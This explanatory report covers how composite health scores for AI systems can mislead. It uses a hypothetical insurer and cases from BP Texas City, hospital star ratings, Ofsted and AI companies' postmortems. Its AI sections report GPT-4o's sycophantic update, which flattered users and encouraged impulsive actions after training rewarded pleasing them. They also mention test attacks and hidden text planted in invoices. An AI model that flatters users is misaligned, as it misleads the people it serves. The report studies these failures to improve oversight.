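Scaling matters most here, although it hardly mattered in the handbook. This is probably because the handbook's scaling options are all mechanical, while someone picked the range from 92% to 98% by hand. In the contest for industrial maintenance agents, Patel and colleagues also found that the scaling of one measure changed the ranks more than the weights did. This kind of analysis can only measure the effects of the choices the tester lists, and only across the options included for each, so the tester should ask people outside the team what else a sensible builder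 might have done.

A reasonable pass condition is that the verdict stays the same in at least 95% of the versions the team considers defensible. The insurer fails because its verdict holds in only 16 of 18 versions, or 89%. Based on the indices, it should settle the accuracy scale first. If it rejects the range from 92% to 98% because it would not stop payments at 92%, April is worse in all 12 remaining versions.

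On the original scale, the two sets of weights and three rules give six versions of the score. January is green in all six, but April is green only in the one the insurer uses.

A company that ranks its AI systems can repeat the ranking under different sets of scoring choices and count how often each system outranks each of the others. Adeleke and colleagues do this for countries, using 47 sets of choices. If one country outranks another under all 47, their order doesn't depend on which of those sets is used.

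### Switching the combining rule on a public dashboard

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that lets readers change the rule for combining scores. It grades AI models on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The team took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded or reframed each one in four ways, and also placed it in a simulated work setting. Readers can choose either the average over all these versions or the worst case, which averages the model's lowest score on each item.

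Switching from average to worst-case scoring lowered the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. The dashboard's grades run from F− to A+ and fit fifteen bands of equal width. On those bands, every model loses two to five grades. Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 87.9 to 73.1 (A to B), and Llama 3.1 8B from 72.4 to 35.8 (B to D+). No model moves more than two places in the ranking, so the switch makes little difference to someone choosing between models. It matters more to someone who requires at least a B, because 13 of the 18 models meet that requirement under average scoring and only three do under worst-case scoring.

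Noise accounts for part of the drop, as with any minimum. Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm, and the worst case may include some of the items that didn't.

The worst case is also milder than its name suggests, because it still averages over items and the four risks. Anthropic's models together score 73.5 (B+) in this view, but only 59.8 (C+) for harmful manipulation. A builder who offers such a switch should therefore include the lowest component score as a third setting.

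Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 17 said they could tell which of the two views it was showing, and 14 said they understood how the choice of view could change the reading of an organisation's rank. Only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. The survey relied on people's own reports and did not test their understanding.

### Replay past incidents

The last test uses real past failures. For each one, the tester notes when it began and when people noticed it, then calculates the health score for the days in between. The calculation may use only readings that existed at the time, because later findings can change the figures. An accuracy figure for March calculated today, for instance, includes frauds that investigators uncovered in June.

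The score passes if, in every incident that falls under one of its components, its status was already something other than green when people noticed the problem. An incident outside those components, such as an outage, shows a gap in coverage. The tester should also replay some months without incidents, because a score that was always red would otherwise pass.

People often notice problems before automated monitoring detects them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Wrong or poor outputs were often reported by users. The generative AI incidents also included more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).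 Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so the figures may be better for mature ones.

Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of incidents to study, but most organisations have few or none. Shadow AI Watch, citing an analysis of survey data from Stanford's AI Index, reports that 8% of organisations had any AI incident in 2025. According to AI News, the survey found that the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but these percentages must refer to organisations that had at least one.

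Suppose the insurer replays four incidents and the score gives warning of all four. By the formula for tests without errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of incidents it would miss is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} = 53\%.$$

The insurer would need 29 incidents without a miss to bring the bound below 10%, and more if several had the same cause. A single miss is much more informative, because it shows a kind of failure that the score can't be trusted to catch. Replay is therefore better at rejecting a bad score than at confirming a good one. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which are the ones a health score most needs to catch.

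The insurer can also test the score on other organisations' incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 in the AI Incident Database for 2025, though it warns that the database favours English-language media and high-visibility events. News reports rarely contain the readings needed for a replay, but the insurer can recreate a similar fault in a copy of its own system and measure all four components. It should set a few incidents aside while adjusting the score and test the score on them afterwards, because a score tuned to catch all four past failures may still miss a new one.

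## How overall scores have reassured people wrongly, and how to report them

Few organisations have had enough AI incidents to learn from them how people come to trust a misleading figure. Better records exist for an oil refinery, hospitals and schools, and two AI companies have published accounts of their own mistakes. Only some of these cases involved a true composite score. In the others, people let favourable figures outweigh a warning without using a formula.

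### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. Operators restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while an indicator showed the level falling. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited.

According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), a very low rate of personal injuries misled BP about process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases). Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, which a site can reduce while the equipment that prevents a rare explosion wears out.

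BP's managers had other evidence. Incidents in which materials escaped containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three people died there in 2004. Even so, in July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing division. On 15 March 2005, a site business plan included a warning that someone would probably die at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

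The figure gave false reassurance that changed what people did. According to a BP vice-president responsible for safety in refining, senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. The US workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

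Bad news also dropped out of reports as they moved up the company. Staff merged the refineries' reports into one for the division, and the division's managers compiled another for BP's chief executive. The 2004 version praised "real advancements" in safety but did not mention the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City.

The injury rate was a single measure, but BP's bonus plan used a composite score, with 50% of the weight on cost and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure, so process safety could deteriorate badly without reducing anyone's bonus. Better figures alone might not have prevented the explosion, since the CSB also blamed budget cuts, neglected maintenance and poor training.

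### Five stars for hospitals with poor safety

The US government's hospital ratings are a true composite. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programmes, gives each hospital one to five stars, and it has acknowledged that the overall rating can mask poor results in one area. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the transcript of a CMS briefing for hospitals, describes the method. Mortality, safety of care, readmissions and patient experience each count for 22% of the score, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. CMS computes each hospital's weighted average and uses the averages to sort hospitals into five clusters, one for each star rating.

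With these weights, a hospital can make up for scoring one point below average on safety by scoring only 0.28 points above average on the other four groups (0.22 ÷ 0.78). Some hospitals therefore received five stars although their safety results were in the lowest quarter. In November 2025, CMS finalised a rule that, since the April 2026 ratings, has limited hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety to four stars if they report at least three safety measures. The cap affected 15 of the 3,203 rated hospitals.

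That number is small partly because the cap only affects hospitals that would otherwise have had five stars. A hospital with equally poor safety but an average worth four stars kept all four. From 2027, hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety will instead lose one star, and Press Ganey adds that none will fall below one. The four-star hospital will then drop to three, but a hospital whose average is worth five stars will still show four. Even under the stricter rule, good results elsewhere can largely make up for poor safety.

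The rule also depends on rank, so there is always a lowest quarter, however safe the hospitals are. A hospital can also leave the lowest quarter because others got worse. An insurer that applied the same rule to its 60 AI systems would downgrade up to 15 of them every month, even if all were secure.

The 15 capped hospitals are evidence of masking but not of false reassurance, because CMS doesn't report whether any patient chose one of them for its star rating or was harmed there.

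### England's one-word school grades

Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, used to give each school a single overall grade, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". Inspectors based this grade on judgements under several headings, but did not calculate it as a weighted average. Safeguarding (keeping children safe) was a limiting judgement, according to the education magazine Tes, so a school that failed on it could be "inadequate" overall even if it was good in every other area.

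This gate caused the opposite problem to masking. In *Ruth Perry*, the coroner, Connor (2023), concluded that an Ofsted inspection in November 2022 contributed to a headteacher's suicide. Connor compared two hypothetical schools, one that was good in every area but had safeguarding faults it could correct quickly, and one that was dreadful in all respects. Both would be rated "inadequate", and staff at both could lose their jobs. At the headteacher's school, the longest estimate for correcting the faults was 30 working days.

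The same case also shows how a good grade can stop people from checking. Schools rated "outstanding" were exempt from the usual inspection timetable, and this one had gone 13 years without an inspection, so parents were reading a very old grade. An insurer that tested its green-rated systems less often would create the same problem.

On 2 September 2024, the government abolished the overall grade for state schools, and for the following school year inspectors gave four separate grades instead. In the press release *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform* (2024), the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, called overall grades "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024), a government blog post, cites Ofsted research in which fewer than four in ten parents and 29% of teachers supported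 overall grades.

A fuller replacement followed on 10 November 2025. Under Ofsted's *Education inspection framework* (2025), inspectors grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Safeguarding is either "met" or "not met", and there is no overall grade. Connor's two schools would now have visibly different reports, and a safeguarding failure would still be obvious.

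### AI updates that passed their tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

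- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that a review of this kind produces hundreds of signals. OpenAI did not describe a formula for combining them, so no composite score misled the company. Its staff had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update, and they released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

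The favourable figures were also not independent evidence. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trials relied on the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trials because of that fault. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when the user trials look good.

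Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the computers serving its Claude models that degraded some answers in August and September 2025. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. That share grew after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". The postmortem does not mention a composite score.

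An average can easily hide a fault like this. If it lowered the insurer's accuracy from 96% to 50% on 0.8% of claims, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because the monthly audit of 500 decisions has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the fault affected 16% of claims, overall accuracy would fall by 7.4 points. Counting requests rather than users also made the problem look smaller than it was for users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble.

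Claude Code had further problems in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company reduced how long the model thinks by default. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but users preferred the intelligence, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
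- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter messages. Several weeks of testing had found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

This case also had no composite score. The first change misjudged how much of one quality to give up for another, which is the same mistake as setting a wrong weight. The other two exposed gaps in coverage, which no rule for combining scores could have fixed. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. Separate figures for new and resumed sessions would have made the second fault easier to find.

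### Gaming the total

When an organisation judges a team on its health score, the team has a reason to improve whichever component is cheapest to improve. This is one form of gaming, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it is supposed to measure. A team with a limited budget gets the most points per euro from the component with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i s_i}{c_i},$$

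where $w_i$ is the weight, $s_i$ is the number of component-score points gained per unit of the reading, and $c_i$ is the cost of improving the reading by one unit. The harm that a failure would cause appears nowhere in this expression. If it costs the insurer's team 10,000 euros to cut attack success by one percentage point and 2,000 euros to raise robustness by one, a point on the health score costs 50,000 euros through security and 10,000 through robustness. The team will work on robustness, although security is the component that has failed.

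Changing the measurement may be cheaper still. The table shows what several steps would add to April's score of 81.4.

| Step | Points added | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cut attack success from 70% to 40% | 6.0 | Harder to attack |
| Raise accuracy by one percentage point | 0.4 | 100 fewer wrong decisions per 10,000 |
| Add 100 test attacks that never work | 7.0 | None |
| Use last month as the reference for PSI | Up to 2.0 | None |
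| Drop the hardest alterations from the robustness test | Up to 1.0 | None |

The last three steps could together raise the score to 91.4, above January's 89.6, without any change to the system. A team might inflate the score this way without meaning to, because each step also has an innocent explanation. For example, test suites need new attacks, and reference periods go out of date.

There is little measured evidence of people gaming composite scores, but some comes from BP's Texas City refinery. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an incident, that staff completed, and its target was 90%. In 2003 BP removed this measure from the bonus formula, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the removal. This is a single site, and budget cuts in the same years probably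 contributed, so it is unclear how much of the fall the bonus change caused. But the fall is consistent with the prediction that people neglect what a composite score leaves out.

Pressure to improve a measure can also corrupt its data. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a risk that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. The reported injury rate falls when people stop reporting injuries, and an AI system's measured accuracy likewise rises when auditors stop recording doubtful decisions as errors.

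AI training provides another case, this one involving a true composite. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, adjusting each model to earn higher rewards. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes in the April 2025 update, including a new signal from user ratings, together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Nobody intended to game the total, but training reinforced pleasing users because it was an effective way to raise that total.

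A status based on the worst critical component removes some of the temptation, because the insurer's team can't get out of red by improving robustness. It also puts more pressure on the security test, so the people who choose the attacks and audit the decisions should not report to the team that runs the system, and nobody's pay should depend on the total. When the testers change a suite or a reference period, they should measure the system with both the old and new versions for one month and publish both results. In April, readers would see an attack success rate of 70% on the old suite and 35% on the enlarged one, and could question the difference.

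### Whether to combine at all

Statisticians have argued about composite indices for decades, and some call the two camps aggregators and non-aggregators. The aggregators' best-known success is the Human Development Index. The economist Amartya Sen was a leading critic of such indices at first, but he came to accept this one because of the attention and debate it attracted. A table of separate figures on schooling and life expectancy would probably have reached fewer newspapers. Similarly, a company board that would never open sixty pages of drift statistics may well ask why a score fell from 90 to 81.

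Supporters of overall scores also point out that people combine figures whether or not they have a formula. OpenAI's staff weighed good test results against a few testers' doubts and decided which mattered more. A formula at least makes the weights visible, so others can challenge them before the decision. But it can only include what somebody has measured. The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" had no score, so a composite of OpenAI's existing tests would have supported the release.

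The non-aggregators object mainly that the total doesn't measure anything. An attack success rate of 70% is the share of attacks that succeeded, and an expected loss of 255,000 euros is an amount of money, but a total of 81.4 has no such meaning. The insurer would also get 81.4 with component scores of 71 for accuracy, 90 for robustness, 85 for drift and 90 for security. That system would get 29 claims in every 100 wrong, while April's gets 4 wrong but lets in most attackers. The two systems need different repairs, and the insurer couldn't tell from the total which one it had.

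Under England's reformed school inspections, which give separate grades, Ofsted judged just 5% of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses, according to Tes' investigation *Revealed* (October 2026). If most schools are uniformly good or uniformly weak, an overall grade would lose little information about them. Alternatively, an inspector's impression of one area may influence the other grades, in which case the separate grades contain less information than they seem to. The 5% figure doesn't show which explanation is right. An AI system's four readings come from separate procedures, so they are less likely to influence one another. An overall score is most harmful when some of those readings are good and others are bad.

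Averages can still hide differences between groups after an overall score is abolished. Greensheets' *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published* (2026) reports that in the first year, at least 85% of early-years providers, state schools and colleges reached the expected standard for leadership and governance. But 51% of schools in London were above that standard, compared with 20% in the rest of England. A single accuracy figure can hide errors on handwritten claims in the same way.

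For a decision about a single system, the case against combining the scores is stronger, since a manager can easily read four separate scores. A manager with sixty systems needs a way to sort them, but sorting by the worst critical component puts the urgent ones first, which sorting by the total may not. The total is still useful for noticing a gradual decline across several components, which an average detects better than separate alarms do. This is a good reason to keep calculating the total, but not to use it to set a system's status colour.

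### A report for April

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) applies this principle strictly. It evaluates the actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. A recommendation has to pass five levels of checks, covering matters such as the evidence, the model's authority to act and the physical consequences. If it fails any of them, the software gives it no total score and leaves it out of the ranking. The paper also says that reports should distinguish the first failed check from the full list of failures, because one recommendation may have several independent faults.

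The insurer can adapt this for a monthly report. The report's status would be that of the worst critical component, judged by the limits and stopping levels the insurer has already set for accuracy and security. On 30 April, the top line would be "Red: security. 70% of test attacks succeed; the limit is 20%." If accuracy had failed as well, the line would name both. The four readings would appear below it.

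| Component | January | April | 95% range for April | Measured | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (critical) | 94% | 96% | 94% to 98% | 20 April | 1 June |
| Security (critical): attacks that succeed | 10% | 70% | 61% to 79% | 22 April | 22 May, or at the next change to the system |
| Robustness | 90% | 95% | 91% to 99% | 22 April | At the next change to the system |
| Drift (PSI) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.019 to 0.031 | 29 April | 1 May |

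Each reading appears in its own units, and the dates keep readers from mistaking an old result for a new one, as happened with the school's grade, which was 13 years old. The security row should also name the attack type that works most often. The average success rate in April was 70%, so that type must have worked at least that often.

The total appears below the table, in small type and without a colour: "Overall score, for trend only: 89.6 in January, 81.4 in April (range 79.3 to 83.5)." ADMITBench withholds the total after a failure because including it would rank an unacceptable action beside acceptable ones. The insurer isn't ranking anything, so it can keep reporting the total during a red month.

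Another line in the report is for warnings that none of the measurements cover. An entry for April might be "A fraud investigator found hidden text in three invoices this month." OpenAI's testers and Anthropic's users both noticed problems before the measurements showed them. A named manager should have to answer each warning in writing before the system can return to green. Otherwise, the line will fill up with remarks that nobody reads.

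According to the CSB, no member of BP's board was responsible for checking its programmes for preventing major accidents, and the executives who considered intervening at Texas City were not required to do so. The last part of the insurer's report therefore names a person and an action for every status. The names here are invented.

| Status | Condition | Who must act | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
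| Green | Accuracy is at least 90%, at most 20% of attacks succeed, and both readings are current | Jonas Weber, lead engineer | Read all four readings and sign the report |
| Amber | A critical reading misses its limit but has not reached its stopping level | Jonas Weber | Repeat the test within two working days and propose a repair within a week |
| Red | Accuracy is 80% or lower, or at least half of the attacks succeed | Elif Demir, head of claims | Stop automatic payments the same day, until a new test meets the limit |
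| No status | A critical reading is missing or has expired | Jonas Weber, then Elif Demir | Run the test within a week; after that, treat the system as red |

Under the table's rules, Demir would have to stop automatic payments in April, even if accuracy and robustness had improved. Demir may still have a good reason to keep the system running, for example because a backlog would leave sick travellers without money. Demir should then record the reason, an end date and a more senior manager's approval, so that the exception doesn't become normal practice. Each person also needs a deputy in case a test fails while they are on holiday.

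The board's report should list every red system by name and count the others by status, rather than average the systems' scores. If 59 systems score 90 and one scores 30, the average is 89, which hides the failed system just as BP's compiled report hid the Texas City deaths.

No study has yet shown that managers make better decisions with this layout, but the insurer can test it in a small trial. It could give half of a group of managers the April result as "81.4, green" and the other half the full report, then ask each manager whether automatic payments should continue.
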